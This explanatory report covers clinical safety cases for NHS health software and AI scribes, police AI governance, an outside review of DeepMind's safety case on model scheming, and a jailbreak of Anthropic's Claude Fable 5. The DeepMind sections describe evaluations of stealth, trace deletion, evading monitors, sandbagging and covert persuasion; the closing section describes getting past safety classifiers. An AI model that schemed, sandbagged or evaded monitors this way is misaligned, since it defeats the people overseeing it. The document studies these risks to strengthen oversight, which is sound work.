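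### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Aviation regulators were judging one type of aircraft with one purpose. They could count all 387 planes and ban them from their airspace. A frontier model has thousands of uses, may change with each update, and may be running where no regulator can see it. A crash is also public, and investigators can compare its wreckage and flight recorder data with those from the previous crash. Many harms from AI leave no such record, so two regulators may not even agree that an accident has happened.

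Aviation also has decades of accident statistics, which allowed the FAA to set a trigger as precise as 0.02. Frontier models have no comparable record, so a similar calculation for one of them would consist almost entirely of assumptions like the one-in-a-hundred figure for pilots.

AI developers and regulators also seldom have an agreed figure for judging a test result. Boeing and the FAA agreed on what a pilot should do when the stabiliser moved by itself, and guidance allowed four seconds for the response. A test in which the pilot took ten seconds was therefore a clear warning to anyone who saw it. Without such a figure, an AI regulator could receive every result a developer has and might still not know which one should worry it.

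## Two safety cases for software in NHS hospitals

Airlines and foreign regulators judged the 737 MAX largely on evidence from its manufacturer. The National Health Service (NHS) in England expects more of the organisations that use health software. It has two standards, published by the Data Coordination Board (DCB). Under DCB0129, the company that makes the software must manage the clinical risks in its design and write a safety case. Under DCB0160, every hospital or other care organisation that uses the software must write another safety case about its own use.

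Both standards apply to any product that provides electronic information for health or social care. They cover patient record systems, prescribing software and AI tools, whether or not the law treats them as medical devices.

### What the maker does and what the hospital does

The maker first lists hazards, the ways its product could harm a patient, in a hazard log. The log records how severe each harm could be and what the maker has done to reduce the risk. A clinical safety case report then summarises the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker has to revisit this work when it changes the product or when customers report incidents.

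A hospital goes through the same steps for its own installation, from the first day of use until it switches the system off. One DCB0129 safety case covers every customer, but each hospital that installs the product needs its own DCB0160 safety case.

Each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to carry out the assessment. The job can be uncomfortable because the officer may have to tell senior managers, partway through a purchase they want, that the product is not ready.

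The hospital's assessment depends on the maker's files. For some NHS contracts, NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that let the user make its own informed assessment. Makers also leave hospitals to manage hazards that the makers cannot control. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, which follows DCB0129, identifies 34 potential hazards, classes nine of them as implementation issues and has a separate chapter on hazards that pass to the implementer. A hospital needs to read such a report to know which risks the maker has left to it.

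### How binding the standards are

The standards rest on section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, but accounts of their legal force differ. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, 2025) calls them legal requirements, under which NHS organisations must not buy software without the maker's assurance or use it without their own. NHS England, the national body that runs the health service, says in its consultation *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that care organisations must "have regard to" the standards. This is a weaker duty, which in English public law usually means that an organisation must consider a standard and need a good reason to depart from it. But NHS England also calls the standards "mandatory" on the consultation's front page.

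Parliament has made a stronger duty available. An amendment that took effect on 7 July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another, on 5 February 2026, allowed the duty to also cover IT suppliers. NHS England says the old duty still applies to the present standards and that future revisions are likely to use the new powers.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and the revisions had not been published when the standards were last open to public comment. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and that its consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. All the focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and all found important gaps, including in the governance of AI.

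### An AI tool that drafts consultation notes

An ambient scribe is a tool that transcribes a consultation and uses a large language model to draft the clinical note. The doctor should check the draft before it enters the patient's record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists what can go wrong, and two of its examples show why the standards require two safety cases.

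Suppose a patient says, "If this turns out to be cancer, I won't want chemotherapy," and the draft records cancer as a diagnosis. The maker can assess this hazard before selling the software. It can run the software on a few thousand recorded or scripted consultations that contain hypothetical remarks, ask clinicians to count the false diagnoses, change the software and test it again. The hazard belongs in the maker's DCB0129 hazard log and the test results in its safety case report.

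Suppose one clinic has not connected the scribe to its record system. Doctors there paste each draft into the record by hand, often with two patients' records open, so a note can end up in the wrong one. The maker can warn customers about this, but it does not know which clinics do it or how busy they are. The hospital can watch the clinic at work, check a sample of records and, if necessary, delay using the scribe there until it is connected. This hazard belongs in the hospital's DCB0160 hazard log, and its safety case report should explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

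Many hazards involve both organisations. The maker's argument about false diagnoses will probably depend on doctors reading the drafts carefully, but NHS England warns that users may rely on them too much. In an invented example, the tool turns a hypothetical remark into a diagnosis once in 500 notes, so a hospital that drafts 200,000 notes a year gets 400 false diagnoses. If doctors catch 95% of them, as the maker assumed, 20 will stay in the records, but if doctors in rushed clinics catch only half, 200 will. The maker's tests would be the same in both cases. The FAA's risk estimate for the 737 MAX depended on a similar assumption about pilots.

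Patients differ between hospitals too. NHS England notes that ambient scribes may work less well for people who have certain accents, dialects or speech disorders, or who speak English as a second language. A maker can report its scribe's error rate for each group, but the hospital has to find out how many of its patients are in each.

### Guidance and warnings from the centre

NHS England first published guidance on these tools in April 2025. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported that this first version already told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents. The current version also tells them to ask for the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A pilot may last up to four months, and suppliers must still follow the rules during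 it.

Many clinicians had started using the tools anyway. In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. He told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* quotes NHS England's warning that liability for non-compliant tools would fall on the local trust (the public body that runs a group of hospitals or other services), the GP practice or individual clinicians. The current guidance is less definite. It describes liability for AI as "complex and largely uncharted", but says the trust is expected to be responsible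 if nobody else is.

To make the buyer's job easier, the centre has since set up a registry of ambient scribe suppliers, which listed 19 by March 2026, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Each supplier certifies itself and provides supporting evidence. NHS England checks only that the submission is complete and does not endorse the products. A busy purchasing manager could easily mistake the registry for a list of approved tools.

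It has also become harder for buyers to judge whether a scribe is a medical device. According to Surrey and Sussex LMCs, which represent local GPs, the June 2025 notice required any tool that summarises consultations to have at least Class 1 medical device status. Under the current guidance, each tool's status depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. Tools that support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are devices, and NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells organisations to pay close attention to what their chosen product can do.

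### How many systems have both documents

Until 2025 nobody had published figures on how far NHS organisations followed the two standards. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and three co-authors requested figures from 239 organisations in England under the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges public bodies to answer requests for information they hold. These organisations were the NHS trusts, including ambulance trusts, and the integrated care boards, which plan and buy care for a region. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of those said how many systems they used. They reported 14,747 deployments in total, counting each product once for each organisation that used it.

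| Safety case reports on file | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| The maker's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| The user's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. The median organisation had both documents for 25.6% of its systems, compared with 17.3% of systems overall, which suggests that organisations with many systems had both documents for a smaller share of them. Sixteen organisations had no system with both documents.

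Individual replies vary widely. Central London Community Healthcare's *FOI/25/360* (2025) reports 48 systems, 32 of them with both documents. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) counted 30 systems but had no validated data on how many had both. A trust without such data could not quickly find out which of its systems lacked a safety case, even after a serious incident.

The figures cover all kinds of health software, including clerical systems, so they do not measure how hospitals handle AI. Trusts also interpreted the question in different ways, and their counts ranged from 3 systems to 1,115. The replies show only that organisations had no report on file for 70.1% of systems, although Oskrochi describes these as systems for which nobody had undertaken a risk assessment. Some hospitals may have assessed a system and lost the paperwork.

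The true position could also be worse than the reported figures. Organisations that gave no usable data may well keep worse records than those that did. The researchers also did not judge the quality of any safety case, and they know of some that organisations had copied from elsewhere or failed to update. Oskrochi and a co-author's consultancy both sell clinical safety services, so they would gain from stricter enforcement. But the NHS organisations supplied the numbers and had no obvious reason to make themselves look worse. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

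### Why the documents are missing

Some organisations gave Oskrochi their reasons. One did not ask for the DCB0129 report when it bought software, because it expected suppliers to provide the report by default, and it kept no record of whether they had. Another asked but received nothing, because some of its systems were older than the standard and some of its suppliers had not understood what the standard required. It installed the systems anyway and planned to assess them at the next upgrade. A hospital without the DCB0129 report can still write its own safety case, but it has to guess at the hazards inside the product.

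Staffing is a second explanation. NHS England says the standards have led to thousands of trained clinical safety officers, but Oskrochi points out that the training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it through online modules. That is little preparation for judging a supplier's claims about a language model, and the NHS may have plenty of qualified officers who also lack protected time for the work.

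Enforcement is also weak, and no central system monitors compliance. A health minister, Baroness Merron, wrote in September 2024 that NHS England was responsible for keeping the standards effective, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*. But each organisation is responsible for its own compliance, so NHS England may not know who follows the standards. NHS England's focus groups asked for better tracking, clearer consequences and a closer link with hospital inspections. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and the published comments are only a selection.

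A council of clinical safety officers has argued that software that has run for years without trouble probably carries less risk. Oskrochi replies that serious faults can stay hidden for a long time. From 2009 to 2016, a coding error in one widely used GP system gave patients wrong scores for their risk of heart disease, affecting at least 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women over nine years.

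These cases are good evidence that a record with few reported problems can mislead. They do not show that a safety case would have found the faults, and Oskrochi chose them because they were bad. A hospital with few trained staff could reasonably assess a new AI scribe before a scheduling system from 2008. It should still record that it has postponed assessing the older system, and why, so that somebody can reconsider the decision.

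### Should hospitals still write their own safety case?

Fewer than one deployment in five has both documents on file, so there is a case for dropping DCB0160 and having a central team examine the makers' files properly. The team could employ specialists whom few trusts can afford, and it would examine each product once, so that trusts would not each have to repeat the work.

A central team, however, would not know about the clinic that pastes notes by hand, or whether doctors in a particular hospital read the drafts. The maker's safety case relies on assumptions about how people will use the product, and only the hospital can check them. If the second document were abolished, nobody would check those assumptions, even in the hospitals that check them now. NHS England's focus groups also concluded that no existing standard could replace the two.

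Oskrochi argues that full compliance is achievable, because 13 organisations reported both documents for every system. This is weaker evidence for trusts with several hundred systems, which face a much bigger job. Eight of the 13 were integrated care boards, which typically use only a few systems, and the largest of the compliant trusts had 50. The focus groups favoured a tiered approach, in which riskier products would need more work. That seems sensible, since a safety officer who must write the same documents for a stationery system and a prescribing system has less time for the prescribing system.

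Hospitals could also share more of the work. Oskrochi proposes a central database of makers' safety case reports and a way for trusts to see one another's DCB0160 assessments. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for ambient scribes during 2026 and 2027. Templates make copying easier, and a copied safety case may contain nothing specific to the hospital that signed it. But much of the content would be the same at every hospital, and an officer who doesn't have to write it can spend the time on local hazards.

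Sharing test results would help even more, because serious errors can be too rare for one hospital to detect. In the example above, 200 of 200,000 approved notes contained a false diagnosis, or one in a thousand. A hospital that audited 100 notes would have about a 90% chance of finding none. If thirty hospitals with the same error rate each audited 100 notes and pooled the results, the chance of finding none would fall to about 5%. Pooling would give only an average, so a hospital with unusual clinics or patients would still need its own checks.

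### Police forces and general-purpose AI

Police forces in the UK face similar questions but work mainly from guidance, such as the College of Policing's advice on building AI tools. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, July 2026), a preprint by two researchers at the University of Leeds, argues that this guidance asks for evidence that forces cannot produce. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. It makes a conceptual argument and does not survey what forces do.

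Relins and Birks start with older, narrow AI, such as software that decides whether two photographs show the same face. A developer building such software has to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure how often the software is wrong. A police force that buys the tool can therefore ask for an error rate and compare it across ethnic groups. It can also learn from other forces that use the same kind of tool for the same task. Relins and Birks acknowledge that none of this made narrow AI safe, but it gave buyers evidence to examine.

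A general-purpose model removes the need for that work. An officer can ask it to summarise witness statements without anyone first defining a correct summary, which may not even be possible. A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because it leaves out an important detail. Bias is also harder to measure. A model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and a comparison of error rates would not detect this. If the officer asks for reasons, the model will generate fluent ones that may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

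Relins and Birks conclude that a force has no evidence to consult before it deploys such a model. Findings from one use transfer poorly to another, so the force has to gather new evidence during each deployment. Most of the organisations involved cannot even scrutinise a vendor's claims. Work that used to be part of building a tool becomes optional and falls to the buyer, who is least able to do it.

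The paper rejects the two safeguards that the guidance mainly relies on, expert evaluation and human review. Experts have no agreed criteria or established methods for the evaluation. To find an error in a long analysis, a reviewer has to know the right analysis already or work it out independently, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Keeping AI out of high-stakes decisions does not solve the problem either, because a routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor reads it to decide whether a child needs protection.

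The argument about human review is strong for some tasks and weak for others. A doctor who checks a scribe's draft has just been in the consultation and can often spot a false diagnosis in seconds. A police officer who checks a summary of four hundred documents has not read them, because the summary is meant to save that work. The officer's position is much closer to the one Relins and Birks describe.

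They also go too far when they say that no established method exists for building evidence before deployment. A hospital can compare a few hundred drafts with recordings and count the omissions and false diagnoses, even though the underlying model can do many other things. Relins and Birks would object that a general-purpose model remains unpredictable even inside a product that looks narrow. The count is still useful, but their objection is a good reason to repeat it whenever the model changes and to expect some errors that nobody thought to count.

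The NHS figures offer only limited support for the paper. Most of the missing safety cases presumably concern ordinary software, which hospitals know how to assess but have not assessed, or have not recorded assessing. General-purpose AI is harder to assess because a hospital or police force may do the work conscientiously and still not know what the result means. A legal duty to produce a document can help when assessments or records are missing, but it does little to help organisations interpret the results.

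Relins and Birks recommend narrow tools wherever they would do the job. For general-purpose AI, they want a pause on operational use in policing until there is adequate evidence, and an independent authority to decide when there is. The pause is hard to reconcile with their claim that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions, because a force can't generate that evidence without deploying a model. Forces could gather some evidence during the pause by running a model on closed cases, or alongside officers who don't see its output until they have finished. But these trials would need people who can design them and interpret the results, and Relins and Birks think there are too few for each force to have its own.

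## The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

Under the NHS standards, a hospital bases its safety case on one that the software's maker supplies. Companies that buy access to a frontier model get no such document from the developer. The closest equivalent is a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025, which argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

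Outside researchers have examined this case twice. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A team with the same two lead authors also tried to use the case as a customer would, for *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026.

### How a safety case is built

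*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments, which implies that somebody will challenge them. A safety case starts with a top claim, which should name the system, the setting and the harm. The argument explains why this claim follows from narrower claims that the evidence supports. Some steps depend on assumptions about the setting, for example that an engineer reads every alert.

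The author then looks for defeaters, the engineers' term for doubts that would overturn a step if correct. The author must either answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Safety cases for frontier models usually rely on one of three kinds of argument, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). An inability argument holds that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that capability, and an alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The choice matters a great deal to customers because inability and alignment are properties of the model and should largely go with it when it is sold, while controls stay with whoever operates them.

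### DeepMind's argument and tests

Mary Phuong and eight colleagues set out DeepMind's case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. According to the April review, it concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is what a model knows about itself and its surroundings, and can put to use. The argument has two premises:

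1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm, whatever its aims. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been much harder.

| Part of the case | What DeepMind offered |
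|---|---|
| Top claim | The model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" |
| Argument | Severe harm needs two abilities, and the model lacks at least one |
| Evidence | Five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness |
| Assumptions | Among others, that people oversee the model at least as well as they oversee employees |
| Defeaters | Among others, that the tests may be too narrow and the model may have underperformed on purpose |

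Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on two stealth evaluations. One required it to spot a chance for subversion, take it, and then alter or delete the traces. The other required it to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. The evaluations of situational awareness mostly placed the model on a Linux computer with a task it could finish only by changing a configuration file, which it did not do reliably. A test of whether models could steer people towards a bad decision was less reassuring, because the models swayed the decision without detection in 35% to 56% of cases.

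The safety case covered internal deployment, meaning use inside the company. DeepMind was concerned that a scheming model might sabotage code, research or decisions. The company expected the conclusion to apply to the model's immediate successors for four months.

### Six reviewers and a public paper

Six people each spent about one day a week for three months on the April review, or roughly four person-months. They did the work through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, with SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, and City St George's, University of London. Some of the six had not worked on a safety case before.

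DeepMind clarified its top claim before the reviewers started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents, and if the company had a hazard log or a fuller risk analysis, they did not see it. They assessed the design and reported results of the evaluations, which were public, but did not rerun them.

The reviewers followed a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a case is complete only when no credible doubt could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one opinion too early. Two of them then checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and afterwards criticising the other's work. The team also modelled the system, traced routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the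 original case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that they are right.

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers first had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. The case did not define severe harm, so they defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. Read literally, the top claim covers every way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming.

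The reviewers then found that the evidence was weaker than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness evaluations tested whether the model could notice that a configuration file needed changing, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They considered two of the five stealth evaluations informative. Overall, the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use.

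One reason is that a model can fail a test without lacking the ability. It may be bad at using tools, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Another reason is that other parts of a deployed system can help the model. For example, a model needs less situational awareness of its own if its instructions describe its surroundings. The reviewers sketched a realistic deployment with eleven components, including memory, tools and monitors, but DeepMind had tested only the language model at the centre.

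The first premise had even less support. It depends on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They cited two incidents against the claim. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in 2012.

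Knight Capital is a poor counterexample, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike events were also both accidents, so they do not show how well oversight catches people who intend harm. CrowdStrike still weakens the premise, because a saboteur with the same access could have sent out the same update and would have needed to stay hidden only until it was installed. The French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is a closer match. In 2008 a trader who had concealed his positions cost it about €4.9 billion.

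The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, although they could not tell whether it had. If it was only a research exercise, some of the missing material matters much less. DeepMind had already listed many of the defeaters the reviewers raised, including sandbagging and weaker oversight of AI than of staff. The reviewers objected that the company neither resolved these defeaters nor explained why it could accept the remaining risk. They described the gaps as typical of the field.

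The reviewers note that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion. This standard probably can't be met. Nobody can establish it by testing behaviour alone, because a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to show it with 95% confidence. The reviewers also want other kinds of evidence, such as records of how the company controls changes to its models, who has authority to stop a deployment and whether anyone has tampered with the tests.

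The review's recommendations to developers mostly concern what reviewers need to see. A developer should state which decision the case supports, define the system and its setting, and specify what would make the case invalid. It should provide a hazard log and the full design of each evaluation and, where possible, let trusted reviewers run tests and read logs. If it has to withhold material, it should say that the material exists and explain its role in the argument.

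### The customer gets the model without the oversight

For the August study, four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, supported by Barrett and Bloomfield, spent twelve weeks playing roles in an imaginary company called RobotCorp. It makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software, and its safety team asks whether DeepMind's case can support that decision.

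DeepMind's safety case mostly cannot be applied to customers' deployments, because it relies on oversight inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about who would check the model's work. Barrett and colleagues wrote in August, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They conclude that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case, because the model's limited stealth makes it safe only if somebody is watching closely enough to catch it.

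Suppose a model hides harmful code well enough to fool a hurried reviewer but not a careful one. Inside Google, careful reviewers would catch it and the claim would hold. At a small company where one engineer approves two hundred changes a day, the same model with the same test scores could do serious damage, even though the developer's evidence would be just as accurate there.

The threshold for harm was also far too high for RobotCorp. DeepMind's case concerned severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, but RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death. A model unable to cause a $1 billion loss might still be able to cause harm that RobotCorp could not accept.

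The team therefore wrote a new case built mainly on controls, including checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots. It had no evidence yet that these controls would work, so it changed the imaginary chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing and testing the controls. The study is a role-play, so it cannot show how often real companies face this problem. But the mismatch the team found does not depend on the role-play, because it follows from the terms of DeepMind's own claim.

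### Component safety cases

Makers of industrial parts also sell to customers whose machines they may never see. They handle this with a component safety case, which makes a claim about the part and states the conditions under which the claim holds. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, the supplier of a compliant part provides a safety manual. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before anyone knows which car it will go into, if the supplier states its assumptions about how the part will be used. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Under EN 50129, which covers railway signalling, the user of the equipment must meet safety application conditions.

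For example, a chip maker might claim that its brake controller is safe if the car has a separate circuit that takes over within ten milliseconds of a reported fault. The carmaker can rely on that claim only if it builds and tests the circuit. Each company provides evidence about the part it controls.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply something similar. It would state the conditions of use, describe the known ways the model fails, and give capability results that help customers judge how strong their own controls must be. The same arrangement could continue down the supply chain. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, point out that a system with its own safety controls can become a component of a larger one. A car factory that buys a RobotCorp robot would rely on RobotCorp's safety case, which would rely on the AI developer's. If RobotCorp failed to meet a condition,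 that would also undermine the factory's case.

### One condition, worked through

RobotCorp's draft contains a condition that an AI developer could adopt with few changes. Its claim about catching harmful code applies to a single configuration, made up of a model version, a set of permissions and a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Adapted for a developer's component safety case, it might read:

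> The claim holds for model version 2.5, with the supplied scaffold and the listed permissions, if two engineers who did not prompt the agent approve every safety-related change. If the version, scaffold or permissions change, the agent may only propose code until the customer repeats the acceptance test.

In the acceptance test, the customer could plant 300 harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many the engineers catch. If they catch all 300, the customer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred similar changes would get through. If one in a hundred did get through, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, which is just under 5%.

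That may not be enough by itself. RobotCorp's draft allows a 1 in 40,000 chance over three months that scheming through product code causes unacceptable harm. The draft assumes that the agent is misaligned, so suppose the agent makes one serious attempt at sabotage in that time. If the engineers miss 1 attempt in 100, the robot's physical limits must stop at least 399 of every 400 attempts that get past the engineers, since 1/100 × 1/400 = 1/40,000. This calculation holds only if the two safeguards fail independently and the planted changes are as hard to spot as the agent's own would be.

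Suppose the developer replaces version 2.5 overnight. Without the condition, RobotCorp might keep relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. The condition requires the developer to announce the new version, and the agent cannot merge code until the engineers have passed the test again. The developer may also need to supply harder examples of sabotage, because a more capable model could hide harmful code better than the old test was designed to handle.

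### Objections

Some critics doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus and that emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. For example, the review of DeepMind's safety case came out almost a year after the paper, long after the four months the paper covered. Developers also improve models' planning and situational awareness because customers want them, so an inability case can depend on a model lacking abilities that its developer is trying to build.

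The usual reply is to give the case an expiry date and list the events that would end it sooner, as RobotCorp's condition does. Test results go out of date just as quickly without a safety case, and a case at least gives its author a place to state when they expire. The objection is stronger against outside review, because three months is a long time when, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI had been about to replace a frontier model that was less than a month old. The April reviewers think closer contact with a developer could save time, because it would have let them send DeepMind's case back early over its scope and ask for the missing documents. It is still unclear whether a full review can keep pace with releases.

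Confirmation bias is a second worry. A company that wants to release a model will tend to find reasons why it is safe, and a structured argument can make weak reasons look rigorous. The April reviewers accept this and propose outside review as the remedy. They also advise reviewers to list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list. But reviewers who set out to refute a safety case may have the opposite bias, and harsh public criticism could discourage companies from publishing at all, as the April reviewers acknowledge. Limiting access to trusted reviewers would reduce that risk but make it harder for others to check their work.

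Decision-makers may also rely on a well-argued case without understanding it, especially if an AI system helped to write it. The August paper proposes that they show they can explain the case, predict how it would change if the system changed, and challenge it. They would also record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. This addresses the problem in Gerlak's study, where specialists learned things that executives did not. The team designed such tests but did not try them. It also left open how a chief executive can justify trusting a technical director, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers.

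Component safety cases suit a brake controller, whose known faults make a fairly short list, better than a general-purpose model, which can fail in ways that nobody has thought of. A developer might also write conditions so strict that hardly any customer could meet them, then blame customers for every accident. A customer can guard against this by asking for evidence that somebody has met the conditions in practice. Still, RobotCorp would have learned at the start, from even an incomplete list of conditions, that DeepMind's claim depended on Google's oversight.

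The August paper predicts that inability arguments will stop working for the most capable models, after OpenAI's agents showed stealth and situational awareness in a real attack in July 2026. An alignment case that held in every setting would serve customers just as well, but the authors know of none. Until someone produces one, each customer has to build its own controls and make its own argument that they work.

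### Developers' safety frameworks

A safety case concerns one system in one setting. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, a company policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so it seems companies could already write much better ones.

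The ratings show the same vagueness that the reviewers found in DeepMind's case. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable threshold. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores are based on what companies have written down, and a company may do better or worse in practice. They are also not fully independent of the April review, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on the ratings and helped conceive the review.

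### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

DeepMind's safety case concerned a model that already existed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a safety case before a frontier training run begins. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, wrote that the plan would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company carried it out in full, though he was unsure that it would be enough. In August, OpenAI had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs provided "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

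Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the evidence for such a safety case has to come from earlier models, smaller runs and tests of the environment that will contain the new model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and controls built into the product once a model has wider access.

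The isolation OpenAI uses in training does not extend to its customers, just as Google's oversight did not extend outside Google, so a customer could learn little about using the finished model from even a sound training case. The decision to proceed also stays inside the organisation, where a company advisory group may review it and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

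OpenAI's outside assessors will see more than DeepMind's reviewers did. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, on terms described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and researchers. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Those are alignment and control claims, which a team with only a published paper could hardly test. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

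## The dispute over Claude Fable 5

OpenAI and its outside assessors agreed in advance on what the assessors could see and publish, but in June 2026 there was no comparable agreement on how to judge a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic had released a few days earlier. The US government restricted the model the day after Amazon's chief executive raised the finding, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer for more than two weeks.

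Anthropic is a party to this dispute and the source of most of the public technical evidence. The government's account comes largely from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Testing before the release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

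Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the release, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of blocked abilities. AISI did make some progress. It developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic had warned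 at the launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

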